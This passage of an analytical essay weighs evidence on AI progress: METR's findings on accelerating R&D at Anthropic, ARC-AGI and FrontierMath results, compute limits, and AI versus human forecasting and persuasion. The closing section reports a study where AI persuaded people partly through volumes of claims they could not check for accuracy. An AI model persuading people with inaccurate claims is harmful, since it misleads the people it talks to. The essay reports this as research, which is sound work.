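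Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan helped run the study and have taken a public position on the question. These biases probably did not decide the result, since the graders were confident and the faults were basic. But the original research took months, and METR's time horizons give no reason to expect success on a project that long. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with more papers and newer models.

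AI companies can also make a lot of progress without publishable papers. Many improvements come from raising a number that a computer can check, and AI does much better at this kind of work. Agents have beaten expert humans at speeding up the training of small language models. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but still do poorly at complex debugging. They also warn that gains from optimisation work may soon diminish.

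The evidence on judgement is mixed. When Anthropic compared research decisions made by people and AI, its 2025 models made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But Anthropic was testing its own models, and a system can make good individual decisions without noticing that the whole project is failing. Kirgis and colleagues' work suggests that today's AI can do much of the labour in the loop, while people still need to choose directions and abandon bad ones.

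### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 7 points. If the ratio of λ to β is 1, each additional point must raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself.

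Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that a newer model made them about four times as productive. If they were right, each point raised productivity by about 9%, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and METR has found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. If productivity only doubled, each point raised it by about 4%.

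The threshold is just as uncertain. The estimate of tenfold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency would lower it to about 7%, below the 9% figure. Faster growth in research effort, which OpenAI's increased use of AI for coding suggests, would raise it again. The calculation therefore gives only mild support to the view that the loop is still too weak. Cunningham and colleagues also believe that each point has recently been worth more, so an average over more than a year may understate the loop's present strength.

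Stronger evidence of acceleration appeared in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. METR had extensive access to internal data, so this is better evidence than a company's account of itself. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

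The estimated size of any speed-up also depends on when one assumes it began. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's yearly gain on the capabilities index rose 1.86-fold if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6. The second figure rests on a large jump within two months, which might have been a single good result rather than a new trend.

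Ramez Naam, who argued in September that there was no sign of an intelligence explosion, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His reading and METR's could both be right, since they concern different companies and different measures. Mowshowitz accepts that the released models, taken alone, can be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this reading out. Outsiders cannot check that, which is a reason for caution about claiming either that progress has accelerated or that it has not.

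Even a real doubling of pace doesn't necessarily mean that the loop sustains itself. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter test for recursive gain, which is that a system has to help build a successor whose next improvement of similar size takes less work, or that can improve further with the same resources. Improvements can arrive faster even as each one takes more work, if the amount of work being done grows faster still. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its main internal platform in August. They may have doubled the pace through sheer numbers. If so, progress will slow again once the company can no longer add computing power so quickly.

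METR nevertheless takes the possibility of rapid acceleration seriously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In August 2025, METR had asked experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, how likely it was that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines algorithms and hardware, would triple by 2029. The median expert answered 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. If the pace at Anthropic has already doubled, those answers look somewhat low.

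Better measurements could narrow the range. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that nearly all the evidence depends on what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes on computing and other capital. Outsiders could then compare the pace of progress with the growth in staff and computing behind it. If the pace doubled again while those inputs grew no faster than before, Narayanan and Kapoor would have strong reason to act on their concession.

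## Whether present methods will stall

Automated research would bring AGI closer only if current methods can reach it or lead to others that can. Some people who make the slow-capability claim doubt this because they think language models lack something essential that further training will not supply. Others think the methods work, but that the computing power, data and money they need cannot keep growing as fast as they have. If something essential is missing, new models should keep failing at particular kinds of task while they improve at others, whereas a shortage of inputs should slow progress on nearly everything.

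### What critics think is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks a machine needs a model of the physical world, which it cannot get from text. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports that he calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. On this view, they should keep failing at questions a small child finds obvious. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave the example that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He believed that no text explains this, so a language model of any size would never learn it. By 2023 chatbots were answering such questions correctly, so that prediction failed. His broader claim may still hold for robots, which have to act in the physical world and not just answer questions about it. But leading models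 now train on images as well as text, and it is unclear how much they could learn this way before the claim would be false.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, thinks neural networks do not reliably form abstractions, general rules that apply to any case. Someone who understands addition can add numbers of any length, but a system that has only absorbed many examples may fail on numbers longer than those in its examples. Marcus called a 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a claim too vague to test because it doesn't specify what score by what date would refute it. He made more precise predictions the same year, listing five things he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029 and offering Elon Musk a bet on them. His predictions about writing long, bug-free programs and formalising mathematical proofs now look vulnerable, but the one about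 cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen does not. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Marcus says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still falls short of conventional definitions of AGI, and that good benchmark results do not show general ability.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed him in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, both emphasise learning on the job. New employees are of limited use on their first day and become valuable by remembering corrections. A language model finishes its training before customers use it, and what it picks up in one conversation is gone in the next unless somebody saves it as notes. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student play once, then sending them away and giving written notes to the next student.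 He also dated his predictions, which makes them unusually easy to test. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, and that by 2032 it could learn on the job as easily as a person.

### Learning unfamiliar games

François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, has done the most to turn his criticism into a test. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how many it already has. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) accordingly defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

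In the Foundation's first test, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. OpenAI's language models improved only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. Then in December 2024 its o3 model, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet responded that all intuition about AI's capabilities would need updating (Willison, 2024).

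Scores on the harder ARC-AGI-2 rose even faster. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and it treats scores that low as noise. By September 2026 the best score was about 95%. In March 2026, the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) still cited scores below 20% as evidence that broad knowledge and fluid reasoning are separate, although newer models had already scored higher.

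Some of this gain may come from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of them, check the answers automatically and train the model on the reasoning that worked. The Foundation believes this has happened with its first two tests, whether deliberately or not. One sign is that Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' number code for colours, in which 3 stands for green, although the code was not in the prompt.

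The Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to be harder to practise for. It consists of small computer games without instructions, and players have to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to get there. The Foundation scores AIs on private games that it deliberately made different from the public ones. If a typical successful human takes h actions to finish a level and the AI takes a actions, the AI scores (h/a)² on that level, up to a cap. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human therefore scores 25%.

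When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Chollet said in advance that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 about 30%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, all on the Foundation's standard setup. Chollet then said progress had been twice as fast as he expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

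OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9% for Astra, but not on the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that these changes raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. People also remember their thoughts between moves, so 99.9% is a fair measure of what Astra can do with a good memory. But it is not comparable with Sol's 7.8% on the standard setup, though TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that this comparison spread widely.

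The Foundation's designers wrongly expected that people would still need clearly fewer actions than AI. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra with OpenAI's setup used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. It also wrote itself a compact notation for each game's objects and rules. This counts somewhat against Marcus, because working out the rules of an unfamiliar game is a form of abstraction.

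The Foundation accepted a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it solved it completely, so its statement that humans can solve every game doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. People are still much cheaper than Astra, whose 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. A human tester cost less than $18 a game.

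The Foundation's policy is to give every model the same short prompt, so heavy prompt optimisation is a poor explanation for Astra's 62.7%, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* relays warnings that Astra's scores depend on it. Training on similar games could explain part of the result, but outsiders cannot check whether it does. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

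Some of Chollet's other claims are harder to judge. In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated Chollet's older remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. According to The Decoder, he instead wants a system that solves problems by assembling programs from a growing library of abstractions. Nobody can test whether such a system would have worked sooner, but systems built on language models have since done very well on all three of his tests.

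In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) makes the more specific claim that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, "has plateaued on true generalization". He may be right, since models that rely on pretraining alone still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But developers now add training in reasoning, so a plateau in pretraining gives little reason to expect AI as a whole to stall.

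### Work that a computer can check

The Foundation's account of where reasoning models succeed has held up better. On this account, they can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and a computer can check the answers exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions, and progress there has been extraordinary.

Tier 4 of FrontierMath is a set of research-level problems collected by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. The best score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. If Tier 4 had the same share of errors, and every error had hidden a correct answer, the 2025 score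 would still have been only about 47%. Most of the improvement must therefore be real. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in graph theory that had no existing answer to memorise.

These results refute the expectation that language models would stall at difficult reasoning in general. They are much weaker evidence about work such as managing people, where nobody can grade a decision instantly. Ord similarly argues in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* that training by trial and error works best where a computer can check the result and companies care enough to run a lot of training, so benchmark gains now overstate progress on other work. METR's finding that models remain weaker at work requiring judgement fits this account. The account would be wrong if models trained mainly on checkable problems became just as good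 at other work.

### Learning that lasts

Recent results have had the least effect on the objection about learning on the job. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, analysts at the research firm Forrester call Astra an early form of AGI but accept that its learning is confined to a single session. The AGI Society considers the published evidence insufficient to call Astra AGI at all. Diario TI sensibly cautions that a missing test does not prove Astra lacks the ability.

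The ARC-AGI-3 results show that written notes can accomplish more than Patel's saxophone comparison suggests. On the standard setup, Astra learned unfamiliar games well enough to score 62.7% with only its own notes. When it could also keep its reasoning, it scored nearly 100%. But a person can finish one of these games in about 20 minutes, while a job involves months of corrections, exceptions and changing circumstances. Developers might enable models to learn over that longer period with better notes, or by finding a safe way to update a model while people use it. Patel's predictions cannot be tested yet because the dates he gave have not arrived.

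### Teenagers and self-driving cars

All of these questions about learning involve data efficiency, or how much a system can learn from a given amount of experience. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took two decades, and Alexander that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project add that people's data efficiency varies by orders of magnitude, so they see no reason to assume that machines will be limited to the human level. They also suggest that a sufficiently data-efficient AI could learn about society from ChatGPT's few hundred million conversations a day.

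The comparison with teenagers learning to drive leaves out their years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. LeCun often points out that a four-year-old has already taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. A fairer comparison is how much new experience a person or a machine needs after this general preparation. By that measure, Astra already learns some unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people do. The games are simple and mistakes in them have no consequences, but the result is direct evidence against a general limit that keeps machines from learning as efficiently as people.

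Faster learning would not remove the whole delay for self-driving cars, because developers also have to show that their cars are safe. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that its cars do at least as well, a company would have to drive them about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Simulations can help, but someone has to show that they match real driving. The long history of self-driving cars is therefore better evidence of slow deployment than of a limit on what AI can learn.

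### What progress depends on

Shortages of money, chips, electricity or training data could slow AI progress even if present methods lack nothing essential. Developers need chips and electricity, and the money to buy them, both to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn most of this into equations. A model's time horizon, Y, depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Efficiency improves according to the same formula by Jones that Cunningham and colleagues use, except that the only input is computing power for experiments. If all computing power grows at the same steady rate g, then:

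growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to more effective computing power, λ is the returns exponent from Jones's formula, and β is the difficulty exponent. In the brackets, the 1 stands for bigger training runs and λ/β stands for better algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. This is within the wide range that Cunningham and colleagues discuss and close to the 3.3-fold yearly growth in AI computing capacity. Spending is growing more slowly than capacity because each dollar buys more computing power as chips improve. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* puts the four companies' planned investment 77% above the previous year's.

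### The trend in Epoch's index

If a shortage were already holding AI back, it should show up in the Epoch Capabilities Index. These scores come from Epoch's published tables, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Release | Score | Points a year since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11.6 |
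| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 15.7 |

Rates of progress calculated between individual models depend a good deal on which models are chosen, and Pixel Magazine gives Astra 169 points. Epoch's fitted trends are more reliable. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later update gave 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress sped up in 2024 and has been roughly steady since, with no sign of a slowdown.

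Cunningham and colleagues put the gain at 7 points for each tripling of algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, algorithms would add about 8 points, a little over half of the annual rise, and computing power would account for the rest. If it grows tenfold a year, a rate they also cite, algorithms would account for the whole rise. That seems implausible when developers are also spending so much on larger training runs, so the tenfold estimate is probably too high or measures something else.

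### Why the inputs may grow more slowly

The cost of computing power is the clearest reason to expect a slowdown. The systems that trained the leading models of 2024 cost about $5 billion each, and the largest system planned for 2026 costs $22 billion to $35 billion. If costs keep rising about sixfold every two years, a leading system will cost around $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030, which is more than the four big technology companies together planned to invest in 2026. Investors will want to see returns before paying for each increase, and larger projects take longer to finish. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that these two effects will soon slow the growth of computing power.

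Electricity could also become scarce. The largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2, has a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the computing power of the largest site grew 3.3-fold a year while chips did 40% more work per unit of electricity each year, the largest site would need about 12 gigawatts after three years. Companies can spread training over several sites, but new power lines and chip factories take years to build.

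These limits may not be close. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch judged that electricity and chip production were the tightest physical constraints, but that a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030. Whether anyone will pay for such a run depends largely on how much revenue AI brings in before then.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, training computing power will grow three to four times more slowly than now. It would then take 20 to 25 years to repeat the progress made in about six years of scaling after ChatGPT. The post also predicts that developers will run out of natural text around then. They can replace some of it with problems that models invent and solve themselves, as with the ARC puzzles. But this works mainly where a computer can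 check the answers, so a shortage of text should do the most harm in fields where it can't, which are also where critics expect reasoning models to struggle.

Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" because the easy ways to use more computing power are running out. Early in 2026 he thought companies could increase the computing power for trial-and-error training about tenfold before it matched the amount they use for pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He also thought longer reasoning could keep raising benchmark scores for a while, but at rapidly growing cost. After that, scaling might matter about half as much as before, unless someone finds a new way to use computing power. He expected only a little slowing in 2026, so the steady Epoch index is not evidence for or against his forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in the subtitle of a 2024 essay that "Scaling will run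 out," but left open when, so Ord's dated forecast is more useful.

Ord also thinks scaling has always been less efficient than it looks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. At that rate, a tenfold increase removes only about 11% of the error. Yet Whitfill and colleagues' figures imply that the same increase roughly triples the time horizon, even without better algorithms. A small reduction in error can therefore greatly increase the length of task a model can finish.

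### If computing power grows half as fast

In Whitfill and colleagues' formula, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power. If computing power grew about 1.8-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, its exponential growth rate would halve, and a time horizon that doubles every four months would double every eight instead.

The table shows how long it would take to get from METR's 16-hour horizon at 50% success to dependable work on longer tasks. It uses Ord's original constant-failure formula, which is somewhat optimistic, and assumes that any slowdown begins immediately.

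| Growth rate of computing power | Horizon doubles every | Eight-hour tasks at 99% success | Month-long tasks at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 4 months | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Half | 8 months | 3.4 years | 6.3 years |
| A quarter | 16 months | 6.8 years | 12.7 years |

A later slowdown would cause a shorter delay. METR published the 16-hour result in May 2026, so on the present trend models would manage the eight-hour tasks around the start of 2028. If the growth of computing power did not halve until then, the month-long tasks would arrive about a year and a half later than on the present trend.

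Whitfill and colleagues forecast longer delays using OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of computing power slows around 2028. They expect models to complete month-long tasks at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the trend implies. They started from the older seven-month doubling time, so more of the growth was still to come when the slowdown began.

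All of these calculations assume that computing power is the only bottleneck on better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it rules out runaway progress through software alone. The calculations also assume that the relation between computing power and horizons stays the same. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The relation was close to what they expected but weakened somewhat for the largest models, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

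The recent change from seven-month to four-month doublings is a reason to doubt strict proportionality. Unless the growth rate of computing power also rose by 75%, something else must have contributed, such as better training in reasoning or AI's own help with research. If computing power still explains only the old seven-month trend and the other causes continue unchanged, halving the growth of computing power would lengthen the doubling time from four months to about five and a half, rather than the eight that strict proportionality implies. The slowdown would be worse if the other causes brought one-off gains that are now fading, as Ord suspects.

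## Whether machines can far exceed people where it matters

Even if methods keep improving and chips and money don't run out, AI could level off because the best people already perform some tasks about as well as they can be done. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is true of several tasks that are central to hopes and fears about AI. They also object to the concept of superintelligence.

### Intelligence, power and tools

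Popular accounts of superintelligence often rank other animals, people and a future AI on a single scale of intelligence, with the AI far above people. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject this picture because intelligence is poorly defined across species and nobody can measure it on such a scale. They think what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People have gained enormous power through tools while their biology has hardly changed. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with a person who also has AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than the two together.

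The AI Futures Project likes to answer familiar arguments against superintelligence with a parody. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) uses those arguments to "prove" that no machine can ever be larger than a human. It argues that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because size could mean height, weight or volume, and that humans have no maximum size anyway because they can stand on chairs or on each other's shoulders. It also argues that no machine could be larger than the same machine and a human together, so researchers would do better to work on stilts.

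The parody refutes the argument from vagueness. A jumbo jet is larger than a person by any sensible measure, and Alexander and his colleagues add that Mozart was clearly smarter than a tree shrew, even if nobody can rank him against Einstein. Likewise, an AI that did nearly every cognitive task far better than the best people would be superintelligent however one weighted the tasks, so superintelligence doesn't require a single scale.

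Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about tools holds up better. A person using AI decides what the AI is for, which is a larger contribution than the almost nothing a person standing on a train adds to its size. This matters a lot as long as the AI does what its user wants. If it doesn't, people cannot treat its abilities as their own, and the fair comparison is between the AI and people with weaker tools. The argument therefore depends on their claim that people can control AI.

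The parody also doesn't show how far machines could exceed human ability. Machines can keep getting larger, but prediction has limits. Even a perfect mind that knows only that a coin is fair will call about half the tosses wrong.

### Irreducible error

The coin is an example of irreducible error, the part of an outcome that nobody could predict from the available information. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is:

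(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the forecaster's error, which skill can reduce to zero, and the second is irreducible. If an event has a 70% chance of happening and a forecaster says 60%, the expected score is 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. Even a perfect forecaster would have an expected score of 0.21.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that many important tasks are like this and that people are already close to the limit. They think the limit can move, since better polling, for example, leads to better election forecasts. But they claim that trained people with fairly simple tools can already extract almost everything the available data contain. In chess, by contrast, AI gains a decisive advantage from vast amounts of computation.

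The AI Futures Project accepts that there is a limit but sees no reason to place it at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed as good as forecasters could get. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified superforecasters who did much better, and the forecasting platform Metaculus later improved on individuals by combining many people's forecasts. These gains are a good reason to doubt claims that the current record is unbeatable, but they don't show how much room for improvement is left, and the AI Futures Project concedes that in forecasting there may not be much.

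Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, expects AI to plateau near the human level. The study found that markets on sports and film revenues beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6%. Alexander disputes the comparison in his Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* Sports leagues deliberately keep matches unpredictable with measures such as salary caps that even out the teams. The sports markets beat a forecaster who always says 50% by only 0.04 Brier points, compared with 0.13 for Metaculus's professional forecasters on mostly geopolitical questions.

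The professionals average a Brier score of about 0.12, while always saying 50% would score 0.25. Nobody knows how much of that error is unavoidable. A perfect forecaster would also average 0.12 if every event had a true chance of 14%, but would average zero if the available facts already settled every outcome. Alexander thinks it about 70% likely that AI will go far beyond the best people. He rates professional forecasters at about 35 on a scale where perfect foresight is 100, and uses rough analogies with past advances to estimate AI's eventual maximum at 56 or 65. He admits these are guesses, and the only good way to find out is to see whether AI keeps improving once it has caught up with people.

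### Predicting world events

Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions based on their view. The first is that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans who work in teams and have simple automated tools. They don't specify how large a lead would count as meaningful.

ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Software generates the dataset questions from regularly published figures on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. The market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, which demand more judgement. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable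 from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no system had done before. A preliminary ranking on dataset questions alone placed 17 entries ahead of the superforecasters.

The human data in this comparison dates from 2024, when superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions, so the institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with today's AI. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 and describes the results so far as more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI outperforming them.

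Some of AI's success on market questions may also come from copying the market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices supplied with the questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but an independent analysis, *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), supports its point. Of the 527 ForecastBench entrants examined, 442 did worse than the market price they had received, and none reliably beat it after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. AI and people may have performed equally well because both were near the limit of forecasting accuracy, or because both stayed close to the same price.

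An earlier result suggests that market prices are not quite at the limit of forecasting accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches the news, reconciles several forecasts of the same event and corrects for known biases. It matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the consensus on a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets. Combining its forecasts with the consensus still gave better results than the consensus alone, so the system must have found something in the available information that the traders had missed.

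Metaculus has run the closest test of the clause about teams. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Its tournament that spring compared the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of leading bots on 99 questions, and hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots could not copy them. The bot team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal accuracy, up from −20.03 in the previous such contest, in the second quarter of 2025. The bots had closed nearly all of the gap between the teams in about a year, though the humans still won narrowly and nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

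An AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. The newspaper doesn't give the margins in points. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, how far a hantavirus outbreak would spread, and what Brent crude oil would cost. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning so soon at 15%.

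The Cup is a weaker test than the number of entrants suggests. Anyone can enter, but few take part seriously. *AI forecasting in 2026* counts 1,130 human entrants in that year's spring Cup but only 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen calls such rankings "exhibition results" in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

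By the prediction's terms, AI has matched trained humans but not yet meaningfully outperformed them, and only some of the questions were geopolitical. But we would expect parity in 2026 whether human forecasters are near the limit of what is possible or AI is in the process of overtaking them. Alexander calls the prediction a great test case that he has been unable to refute decisively, and he expects a clear answer within about two years.

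The way AI caught up with human forecasters already casts some doubt on the contrast with chess. The Preseen forecaster thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than a person's, but that its speed lets it replace judgement with research. In half an hour it can do work that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. Computation seems to help AI forecast, though so far only enough to match people.

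Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that human forecasters can use AI for the same research, and many do. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recommends using superforecasters and AI together. But if the "simple automated tools" in the prediction include the best AI forecaster, people can always match AI by copying its answer, and the prediction can hardly fail. It would be more informative to test whether people's changes to the AI's forecasts improve them.

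AI forecasts could also have a larger effect than human ones without being more accurate, because they are cheaper and faster. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. A government that would consult people about one possible war could ask AI about hundreds.

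Forecasts help governments most when they compare policies, and AI is still weaker at such comparisons. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* judged in 2026 that AI equalled or beat top humans on standard forecasting questions. But experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still considered it worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to test whether AI can predict the effects of a decision, because researchers can reload a saved game and change one thing. Forecasts several years ahead will take longer to check.

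### Persuading people against their interests

The second prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

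In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

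| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This did not make them significantly more persuasive. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

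The AI's advantage came from the amount it wrote. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The result at equal speed and length gives Narayanan and Kapoor's view some support, since it suggests that AI is not inherently better at arguing. But nobody has to impose those limits outside an experiment, so in text conversations AI has the kind of speed advantage that they associate with chess.

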